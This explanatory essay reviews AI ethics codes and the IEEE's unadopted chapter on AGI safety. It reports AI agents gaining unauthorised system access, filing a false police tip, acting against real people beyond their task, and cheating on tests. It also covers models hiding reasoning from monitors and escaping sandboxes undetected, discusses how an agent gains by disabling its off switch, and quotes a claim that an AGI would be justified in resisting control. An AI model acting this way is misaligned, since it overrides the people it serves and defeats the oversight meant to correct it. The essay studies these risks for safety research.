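# How AI ethics codes and professional guidelines address the safety and beneficence of artificial general intelligence

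## What are AI ethics codes, and what do they mean by AGI, safety and beneficence?

An AI ethics code is a published document that sets out how the people who build or sell artificial intelligence should behave. Engineering societies, standards bodies, governments and AI companies have written many of them, most since 2016. They mostly concern systems in ordinary use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Much less of the guidance concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as humans across intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. The fullest treatment by a professional body comes from the IEEE, a worldwide society of engineers, whose volunteers drafted a chapter on the safety and beneficence of both in 2016 and 2017. The IEEE left that chapter out of its final edition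 in 2019.

### Five kinds of document

Documents called "codes", "principles" or "guidelines" differ considerably in force. It helps to know who wrote each one, for whom, and what happens to someone who ignores it.

A code of conduct is a professional society's set of rules for its own members. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, revised its code in July 2018 for the first time since 1992 (ACM, 2018). The revised Code includes a section on compliance. Under the ACM's enforcement procedures, a person who suspects a member of a violation can file a complaint that identifies the relevant provision. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the task force behind the revision, has described repeated violations that ended in a revoked membership and a ban. This penalty is mild compared with losing a medical licence, which forces a doctor to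 stop practising, because people can write software without belonging to the ACM.

An ethics guideline has no members who are bound to follow it. One example is *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, whose first version already included a chapter on AGI. The initiative wanted to reach every stakeholder in the design and development of such systems, so it released the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets any organisation use it. An AI company may adopt all of the advice or none of it, and no one checks whether the company follows it.

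The same initiative also proposed subjects for consensus standards. A standards body adopts a standard through a formal process, and an assessor can often tell whether a company conforms to it. The IEEE's executive summary of version 2 lists these projects, starting with P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, followed by projects on transparency, algorithmic bias and data about children. A company that disregards a standard usually breaks no law, unless a statute or contract makes the standard compulsory, but it loses the right to claim conformity, which some customers ask for.

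A company that writes a charter is setting rules for itself. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter names no outside body that could hold the company to this. A company can also rewrite its own commitments. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but wrote that the company must be prepared to update its positions. He promised to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change.

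The last kind of document is a code of practice backed by law, such as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the code. Signing is voluntary and creates no new duties. Companies that sign get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, while those that decline must still comply and prove it by other means. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines, so this is the only one of the five kinds of document where ignoring the substance can directly cost a developer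 money.

### AGI and superintelligence

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military automation and technological risk, but almost nobody noticed. Around 2001, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities, and "artificial intelligence" already covered spam filters and chess programs. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Hu Zhe recounts this history in Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on why the industry still cannot agree on what the term means.

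Version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design* bases its account of AGI on a definition of intelligence by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they distilled some seventy definitions they had collected into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this approach, AGI is AI whose ability roughly matches a human's across intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far ahead of the best humans in practically every field. These definitions do not require consciousness or good goals, so a superintelligent machine could pursue something dreadful.

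Legg and Hutter also gave their definition a mathematical form. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that yield a bounded reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula is exact and nobody can use it as it stands, because no procedure can compute K in general. It tells a developer what intelligence is supposed to be without telling anyone whether a particular system has reached the human level.

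A vague definition of AGI is a serious defect in an ethics code, because a rule that starts to apply "at AGI" needs some way to establish that AGI exists. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how to count the work. It also suggests that the company's promise to assist a rival might take effect at "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so someone would have to judge both what counts as success and how probable it is.

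The definition of AGI once had financial consequences as well. Microsoft held exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived. The programmer Simon Willison has traced the clause through its versions up to April 2026, when it was replaced by fixed dates, which leave much less to argue about.

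European legislators instead chose a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This is a crude proxy because it doesn't directly measure what a model can do, but developers can calculate it from their own records and regulators can check it.

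AGI has no comparable figure, and Hu counts four incompatible definitions of it. OpenAI defines it by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that people in many of these disputes confuse generality with level of ability, which are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore argues that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, a view he published in 2023. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks that a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power than today's models do. A rule that took effect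 when AGI arrived would have been in force for three years on Agüera y Arcas's view, but would not yet apply on Bach's.

The question was less urgent when the IEEE's volunteers wrote their drafts, because AI systems were much narrower then. In 2016 the most celebrated one, DeepMind's AlphaGo, played a single board game, and in 2019 OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, a program that continued passages of text. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. In ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the aim of an unfamiliar game without instructions, it scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% when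 it could keep its reasoning from one request to the next. Within days of the release OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Long, unsupervised work is still a weakness. According to Hu, Astra can work alone on tasks for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate, and an AI system left to run a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in four months. Brockman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, both declared that AGI was here, but the AGI Society observes that neither gave a definition or a test. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts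 disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists were sceptical.

### Safety, alignment and loss of control

In ordinary engineering, safety means that a product does not cause unacceptable harm. People who write about AGI usually use the word more specifically, to mean that a very capable system keeps doing what people want and that people can stop it if it does not.

Alignment, the first half of that, means making an AI system pursue what its designers, users or society intend. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the number of customer complaints, and the agent removes the complaint form from the website. The agent has followed the instruction, but not in the way the company intended. A more capable agent would have more ways to do this.

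The phrase "designers, users or society" covers three groups that may want different things. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two research communities that use the word "alignment" differently. Safety researchers treat it as a problem of control, meaning how to hold a system to its objective, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests the objective represents. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Co-authorship is an imperfect sign of who reads whom, but the split helps to explain why a document on "AI ethics" may discuss biased data at length without mentioning systems that resist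 shutdown.

People fear that if alignment fails in a sufficiently powerful system, the result could be loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, systems would need certain capabilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a propensity to use them harmfully. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely. The panel found that models had become better at planning and undermining oversight since January 2025, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

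The EU code's wording is broader. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it as describing the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The wording doesn't require the loss to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared it with the panel's earlier report and found that the two cover different outcomes and timescales. If operators spent an afternoon unable to stop an agent, the incident might fall under the EU definition but would hardly fall under the panel's.

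Stix and colleagues propose distinguishing degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They warn that without such a scale, officials may raise false alarms over small incidents or miss early signs of large ones. They also note that a plain malfunction could cause loss of control, so solving alignment would not remove the risk altogether, a point that discussions of alignment tend to overlook.

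### Beneficence

Beneficence is the duty to do good, as distinct from the duty to avoid harm. The word came into research ethics largely through the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects. The US health department still hosts the text as *Read the Belmont Report*. In everyday speech beneficence suggests kindness beyond what anyone owes. The commissioners deliberately made it an obligation and gave it two rules: do not harm, and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms". (Their version thus takes in the avoidance of harm, which many later AI documents list separately.)

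The two rules can conflict. Researchers often cannot learn what is harmful without exposing someone to risk, and the commissioners admitted that the hard part is deciding when the hoped-for benefit justifies that risk and when researchers should forgo the benefit. They placed the obligation on both individual investigators and society at large, which has to consider the long-term benefits and dangers of research as a whole. Society's obligation is closer to the case of AGI, because the risks of a superintelligent system would fall on people nobody had asked, whereas a medical trial has identifiable subjects who can refuse to take part.

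The Belmont Report places the question of who receives the benefits under justice, a separate principle from beneficence. The separation is useful because an AI system can be safe and do real good for its customers while most people get nothing from it. For example, a system might design excellent medicines, do what its operators intend, accept shutdown and injure no one, but its owner might sell the medicines at a price that only one person in fifty can pay.

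Access to real AI systems is uneven too, if less starkly. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's briefing on the panel's findings, reports that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but below 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This suggests that benefits will not spread evenly by themselves, although low use doesn't prove low benefit, since a farmer may gain from a drug or a crop that AI helped someone else to develop. OpenAI's promise of AGI that "benefits all of humanity" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposed "common good principle", that superintelligence should serve everyone, both combine the Belmont principles of beneficence and justice. A developer could keep the beneficence part of such a promise and still break the part about justice.

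## What did the IEEE chapter on AGI tell developers to do?

Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah chaired the committee that wrote the IEEE's chapter, "Safety and Beneficence of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) and Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)". Bourgon worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to control machines smarter than people. Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. The chapter fills seven pages of version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* (December 2016) and ten pages of version 2 (December 2017), and most of the advice is the same in both.

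The committee assumed that highly capable AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that a good outcome was not guaranteed. It then discussed a series of "issues", each with some background and a "candidate recommendation". The recommendations were provisional, since the IEEE published both versions for public discussion. MIRI researchers wrote several of the papers that the chapter cites, and its closing norm comes from Bostrom, so it summarizes early AI safety research more than engineers' practical experience. That field was still small enough in 2018 that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) covered its problems, design ideas and public policy in about twenty pages.

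### The failures the committee wanted to prevent

The committee's main worry was that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. It measured capability by how complex an objective a system can pursue, how independently it can do so, and in how many domains. The chapter's list of failures draws on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, but describes each failure in only a few words. Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses an AI system to schedule patients and scores it by their average waiting time.

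The hospital might have specified the objective wrongly. The scheduler can lower average waiting time by turning away people with complicated illnesses and filling the day with patients who have sore throats. Doing so improves its score, so the fault lies with whoever chose the score.

A scheduler might also seize its reward channel, the route by which it receives its score. If it can write to the database of waiting times, it can edit the times without any patient seeing a doctor sooner. A better definition of waiting time would not help, because the system no longer has to affect the hospital to score well.

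Changed conditions, which researchers call distributional shift, can cause problems even if the score is sound and the database is secure. A scheduler trained on data from three ordinary years may keep booking appointments as before during an epidemic, without any sign that its predictions have become worthless.

Unsafe exploration is a hazard of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and seeing what reward follows. The scheduler might leave the emergency department without a doctor for a night to find out whether it needs one at four in the morning. Somebody could die if the scheduler tried this in a real hospital instead of a simulation.

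The committee also worried about "convergent instrumental subgoals", an idea it took from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who argued that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. For example, a hospital scheduler meant to cut waiting times could cut them further if it controlled more beds and staff, and it would stop making progress if someone switched it off. A sufficiently capable system might therefore gather resources and protect itself even though nobody gave it either aim, unless its objective explicitly discourages this.

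In 2016 most of this was argument and small-scale experiment, but ten years later there are incidents to compare it with. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once misconfigured a test of hacking ability so that no one could solve it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing systems. This did no damage but set off a security alert. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists more serious cases from 2026. OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

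The institute's case fits the committee's worry about objectives well, since the model tried to pass the test by means its testers had not intended. It is weaker evidence for convergent subgoals. The model did seek access to other computers as a means to an end, but one broken test can't show that systems with very different goals will seek the same sorts of power, as the theory predicts.

### Seven technical goals

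The committee asked research teams to put significantly more effort into safety as capabilities grow and to cultivate a "safety mindset". It adapted the phrase from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who gave the example of a toy ant farm that comes with a card the buyer posts to the manufacturer to receive live ants. Most people see a sensible way to deliver ants, whereas a security person notices that the company will send live ants to any address written on the card. The committee wanted AI researchers to examine their own systems in that way before anything went wrong.

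The chapter then set goals for all AI research teams, five in version 1 and seven in version 2. The first is to contribute to research on concrete safety problems such as those above. For a team, this means staff time and publications, but the chapter doesn't specify what share of the budget to spend, so a laboratory with one part-time safety researcher could claim to comply.

The second goal, transparency, is much more demanding. The committee wanted human operators to be able to understand a system's reasoning, and it asked teams to build and share tools for inspecting and debugging advanced systems. It also asked teams to understand how and why a system works well enough to ensure that it avoids the listed failures, even after a rapid gain in capability or a move from a small test environment to the wider world. A team that took this literally would need not only a good test record but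 also an explanation of why the good behaviour should continue in untested conditions.

Under goal three, teams should build secure environments for developing and testing potentially unsafe systems, including ways of "boxing" them, which means limiting what they can reach. Even specialists find this hard. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the scope of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most evaluation activity around the end of September. The agents had internet access because the testers wanted to give them the tools a real attacker would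 have, so the realism of the test contributed to the danger.

The fourth goal is that systems should fail gracefully. If the hospital scheduler encounters a pattern of arrivals unlike anything in its training data, it should detect this and hand the bookings to a person. The committee listed hostile inputs, unfamiliar data and "unexpected rapid capability gain" under this goal. Engineers usually plan for components that get worse, but a sudden improvement can also invalidate a safety test, because the testers examined a weaker system than the one now running.

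Goal five is that systems should be corrigible. A corrigible system helps its operators shut it down and modify it, or at least does not resist. The committee took the term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, who showed that corrigibility is harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and there is a 30% chance that the operator will press the off switch. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, its expected value is 10, minus whatever value it loses in disabling it. Even without malice or a survival instinct, the agent therefore gains by disabling the switch whenever that loss is less than 3.

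One fix is to give the agent a reward of 10 for being shut down as well, so that it is indifferent to shutdown. But it then has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into any new system it creates. If the reward for shutdown is slightly too high, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none fully satisfactory. The committee also cited a more encouraging result for simpler learning systems. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some standard learning methods do not teach an agent to avoid interruption, and that others need only a small change to avoid this problem. Under goal five, the committee therefore asked teams for a property that researchers could define and partly achieve, but not guarantee in a highly capable system.

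Both goals that the committee added in version 2 concern how a system learns what people want. Goal six is to find ways for systems to learn complicated behaviour and goals from human feedback and examples, although such feedback is expensive and sometimes inconsistent. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, without writing down what a backflip is. They showed a person about 900 pairs of short clips and asked which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. Developers now train language models with descendants of this method, so goal six turned out to be the most commercially useful item on the list. The objective can still be wrongly specified, because a system that learns from human approval learns what people approve of when they look, and people can approve of a wrong answer that sounds right.

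In goal seven, the committee asked teams to build extensive layers of knowledge and automated reasoning into their systems, so that the systems would have enough common sense to foresee and avoid bad side effects. This engineering advice has held up less well. Language models gained a great deal of common sense from training on text, without a separate layer of hand-built knowledge. The remaining problem is that a system may correctly predict a side effect and still cause it, if its training gave it no incentive to avoid it.

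### Safe by design

According to the IEEE chapter, a team that hopes to build a highly capable AI system should take great care at the outset to choose a method whose results it will be able to align. This is because some methods produce systems that are much easier to align than others, and switching methods late in a project may be very difficult.

The committee described a spectrum of methods, with natural selection at one end. Natural selection built brains by "hill climbing", keeping small changes that worked and discarding the rest. Brains are very capable but very hard to understand, and nobody would know how to rework one so that it could be trusted with unchecked power. AI built by brute search might be just as hard to align. Imaginary systems that are perfectly rational and understandable are at the other end. The committee expected real systems to fall in between, with some human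 design and some hill climbing.

As an analogy for the harm a bad early choice can do, the chapter describes how the programming language C handles text. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special zero character, the "null terminator", so a program that copies text keeps going until it meets a zero. C's designers could have stored the length in front of the text instead, but they preferred the terminator because it saved memory and seemed more elegant. If a program has set aside room for 16 characters and an attacker supplies 40, a routine that copies without checking the available space writes the extra characters over whatever lies next in memory. Attackers can use this error, called a buffer overflow, to take control of a program. With the length stored in front, a program could have checked whether the text would fit before copying any of it. Decades of software came to depend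 on the original choice, and the committee noted that buffer overflows were still among the most common and damaging kinds of vulnerability.

The analogy supports the claim that early choices are hard to undo. It does less for the claim that teams should choose a safer method, because C's designers had a workable alternative in front of them that cost a little memory. In 2017 nobody could point to a way of building highly capable AI that was known to be easy to align and cost only slightly more. (Storing the length would not have been a complete cure either, since a programmer can still forget to check it.)

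The committee derived from this argument its rule of thumb that dangerous systems should be "safe by design". A system meets this standard if the outside precautions are unnecessary when everything goes according to plan. For example, the committee said, a system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but cannot do so because its actions are restricted is not safe by design, even if it never harms anyone. The committee said teams should still use every appropriate precaution, including boxes and monitors, but as fail-safes and not as the first line of defence. Yampolskiy and Fox went further in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which the committee cited on review boards. They called it misguided to limit the harm AI does by constraining its behaviour, and wanted engineers to build systems with human-friendly values.

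A system that does not need its restraints is preferable because restraints have to work every time, and if the system is working against them, they have to withstand each new model's greater ability to get around them. But no one can check whether a system meets this standard by watching its behaviour, because a system with no incentive to manipulate people may act the same for years as one that merely lacks the opportunity. To tell them apart, a team has to understand what goes on inside the system, so safety by design depends heavily on the transparency that the committee asked for in goal two.

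The phrase "Safety by Design" outlasted the chapter, which the IEEE dropped in 2019. The renewed IEEE initiative, whose executive committee agreed on the new plan in 2023, intended to write a report promoting a "Safety First Principle" and "Safety by Design" throughout the life of an AI system. This use of the phrase is looser than the older committee's, whose test was whether a system would still be safe if someone removed its restrictions.

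### Can people follow the reasoning of today's models?

Developers chose one of the less understandable methods. They make a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the model gets better at predicting text, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for successful answers. This is hill climbing on an enormous scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opens his essay on such systems, *An Alien Mind* (2026), with a part headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". He recalls the night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. He and a colleague spent that night wondering how to alert others.

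The committee's argument implies that today's models should be hard to align, and AISI says that alignment is not solved. But the committee did not anticipate that the hill climbing would also produce models that write out their reasoning steps in ordinary language, in a "chain of thought", before they answer. People can often read this text to learn what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can search the text for an intention to misbehave. They also warned that the opportunity might be fragile and asked leading developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

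A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the model cannot easily alter it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to do this. By September, however, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. She pointed out that Pachocki had signed the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

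The most thorough evidence so far came on 2 December 2026 from AISI, which tests models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, define a monitorable agent as one that can be caught when it does something undesirable. They conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute had already warned of such a decline in May, in a report based on 25 expert interviews that it introduced under the title *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

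Researchers tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. They rated each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives estimated limits of about 6 minutes for earlier models and about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. Forty minutes is short compared with the tasks that companies now give to agents, so a model may still need to write out some of its reasoning during a long project. But a long project consists of many short steps, and a monitor that reads only the text may miss whatever the model works out silently within each one.

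In another experiment, the researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. It would be most useful to know how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use, but the institute has no figures on that.

Another set of simulated trials tested whether agents could escape a restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs. If it refused as often in the weakest environment as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The researchers also used a pre-release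 version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of the problem to ordinary progress. It reports that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If they are right, the problem can grow even when developers are careful, because the same improvement that makes a model worth selling makes its reasoning harder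 to read.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, offer evidence on the other side. They describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its eventual output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less readable with other researchers' methods, such as compression or training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. Training against a monitor could teach a model to hide things, but this method doesn't do that. Three damaged models are a modest test, and nobody has shown that the technique would work in a system like Astra, but the result suggests that the decline isn't inevitable.

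AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors, often one AI model reviewing another, as a core approach to stopping agents before they cause harm. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its arguments that its systems are safe. The committee wanted monitoring as a fail-safe, but it has become a large part of the defence, and it is getting weaker just when developers need it most. The committee was right to distrust such an arrangement. But a laboratory that followed its rule about fail-safes too literally today might neglect its monitors, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. Until someone knows how to build a highly capable system that is safe by design, the rule works better as a long-term aim than as a guide to what laboratories should fund this year.

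### Advice for institutions

In the second half of the chapter, the committee warned that cognitive biases may make researchers too optimistic about the benefits and dangers of their own work. Researchers will also face moral questions that their training has not prepared them for, including whether some AI systems might have moral weight. The committee's main remedy was review boards like those used in medicine and social science.

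The committee recommended that any organisation aiming to create very capable and autonomous AI set up a board of impartial experts with varied knowledge and experience. The board should work with researchers from the start of a project and ideally follow standards common to the whole field. To persuade institutions, the committee added that boards protect them from legal liability and damage to their reputation. This is probably true, but a board that exists partly to protect a company's reputation has a motive to keep bad news quiet, which makes it harder for the board to be impartial.

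In version 1, the committee cited Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Lucid AI, as having already established boards, and encouraged others to follow their example. In version 2, it remarked instead that little was known about DeepMind's board. This correction was sensible, because nobody can follow a board's example without knowing who sits on it or what it has reviewed.

The most practical piece of advice is that a team should decide in advance which events will trigger a special review. The committee suggested three:

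- The system dramatically outperforms expectations.
- It improves itself rapidly.
- It fails to be corrigible, for instance by resisting a shutdown.

Settling these triggers beforehand matters because a team excited by a surprising result is badly placed to judge whether it is alarming. Each trigger still needs a number or a definition. Developers can tell that a system has outperformed expectations only if someone has written those expectations down. AISI notes that developers now use AI systems to speed up AI research, so a board would have to say how much acceleration is too much, even though rapid self-improvement may have seemed easy to recognise in 2017.

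The committee's three events also leave a gap, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Agents can break into another company's computers in pursuit of a task without outperforming a forecast, improving themselves or resisting being switched off. The committee offered the three events as examples, so a board could add a fourth for agents that exceed their authority. On present evidence, this fourth event would occur most often.

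Boards see only what people bring to them. The committee also recommended that researchers who believe their laboratory is falling behind the best safety practice in the world be able to say so to the wider research community without fear of retribution. This goes further than an internal complaints procedure because it involves telling outsiders, some of whom work for competitors.

It is not obvious how this fits with the committee's advice on secrecy. The committee wanted AI researchers to discuss safety problems freely across companies and countries, and it worried that commercial development would erode the academic tradition of openness. It found the case for sharing other results less clear, because advanced AI could be worth a great deal of money and shift the balance between states, so a team should weigh the risks of publishing against the benefits. But the same fact can belong to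 both categories. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading laboratories to publish how their models' skill at predicting text relates to what the models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Safety researchers need that information, but competitors could also use it to judge how good the underlying model is, so a worried employee could easily find that the evidence of a safety problem is a trade secret.

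The committee's remaining proposal is the most ambitious. Because a team that deploys a highly capable system would hold so much power, researchers should look for designs that lead to good outcomes "regardless of the moral fortitude of the research team". Good results should depend as little as possible on the virtue of the operators. (The chapter then ends with Bostrom's common good principle.)

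This is in tension with corrigibility. Operators with bad intentions could modify a fully corrigible system to serve themselves. A system that refuses to let bad operators change it is safer from them, but it has to judge who they are, and if it judges wrongly, nobody can correct it. One option is to make the system correctable but divide the authority to correct it, so that no single team can redirect it alone. The review boards might have contributed to that, but the committee asked them to support and oversee researchers and said nothing about who should have that authority.

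## Why did the IEEE chapter never become official guidance?

The only reason the IEEE has given is that the chapter had not finished its review when the final text of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the First Edition, came out in 2019. The IEEE does not appear to have published the chapter since. Inclusion would not have made it official policy, because the First Edition opens with a notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily those of the IEEE. Inclusion would only have changed the chapter's status from "candidate recommendation" to "recommendation".

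### Two drafts for comment

IEEE released version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) on 13 December 2016 as a request for input and accepted comments from anyone until 6 March 2017. That December, a committee co-chair wrote on the website Robohub that the document was "not set in stone". About a hundred experts had worked on it, and it drew over two hundred pages of comments. By version 2, a year later, the initiative had more than 250 members. IEEE (2023) counts more than 700 volunteers and more than 500 pages of feedback across all three versions.

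IEEE's *Executive Summary* of version 2 explained that the initiative used the word "candidate" so that nobody would take the recommendations as final. It added that the document was neither an IEEE position nor a code of conduct, and that members of a committee might not yet agree on the text printed under their names. A developer who read the AGI chapter in 2017 therefore couldn't treat its seven technical goals as IEEE's view, or even be sure that the whole committee agreed with them.

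The summary was also more skeptical about the subject than the one a year earlier. In version 1, the initiative wrote that highly capable AI might transform the world. In version 2, it titled the same part "Safety and Beneficence of Alleged Artificial General Intelligence" and attributed the claim of danger to "some theories". It put the topic under "Future Technology Concerns", along with autonomous weapons, mixed reality and affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotion).

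To settle the final content, the initiative planned for representatives of all the committees and standards groups to set criteria. Members would then vote on each candidate recommendation under the IEEE standards association's consensus rules. It is unclear whether they ever voted on the recommendations in the AGI chapter.

### What critics said

An early reply to version 1 was hostile. On 12 January 2017 the research team of a company called Artificial General Intelligence Inc. objected that nobody had shown AGI to be anywhere close to existing. The team accepted ethical rules for driverless cars, which clearly put lives at risk, but complained that the IEEE had not separated products from pure research. Requirements meant for commercial engineering might then slow or stop scientific work that endangered no one. The team wanted limits on particular products, and fewer limits on research.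 (Some of the IEEE's own volunteers had a similar worry: the economics committee's list of issues in version 1 includes "Any AI policy may slow innovation.")

The company's forecast has held up badly, since today's systems are far more capable than anything that existed in 2017, whether or not they count as AGI. The proposed line between research and products has not held up well either. The agents in the OpenAI and AISI incidents of 2026 were in internal use or under evaluation, so rules that applied only to products would probably not have covered them.

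The team also argued that a real AGI would set its own goals, might not like being "bound" as a slave, and would be justified in fighting back. This argument fits poorly with the claim that there was nothing to worry about. If a system smarter than people could escape their control, its developers have good reason to think about its goals before they build it. The committee distrusted restraints for much the same reason.

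The committee had given its main answer in version 1, where it warned that safety may be difficult to retrofit into more capable systems. The summary of version 2 adds that some AGI designs probably cannot be aligned with human interests, so developers should find out how each design behaves as it becomes more capable. If that is right, a developer who waits for a dangerous system to appear will already have chosen a design, which is the choice that matters most. The company could have replied that nobody in 2017 knew which design to make safe, so some early effort was bound to be wasted. That hardly justifies doing no early safety work, though it is a reason to keep the work inexpensive and varied.

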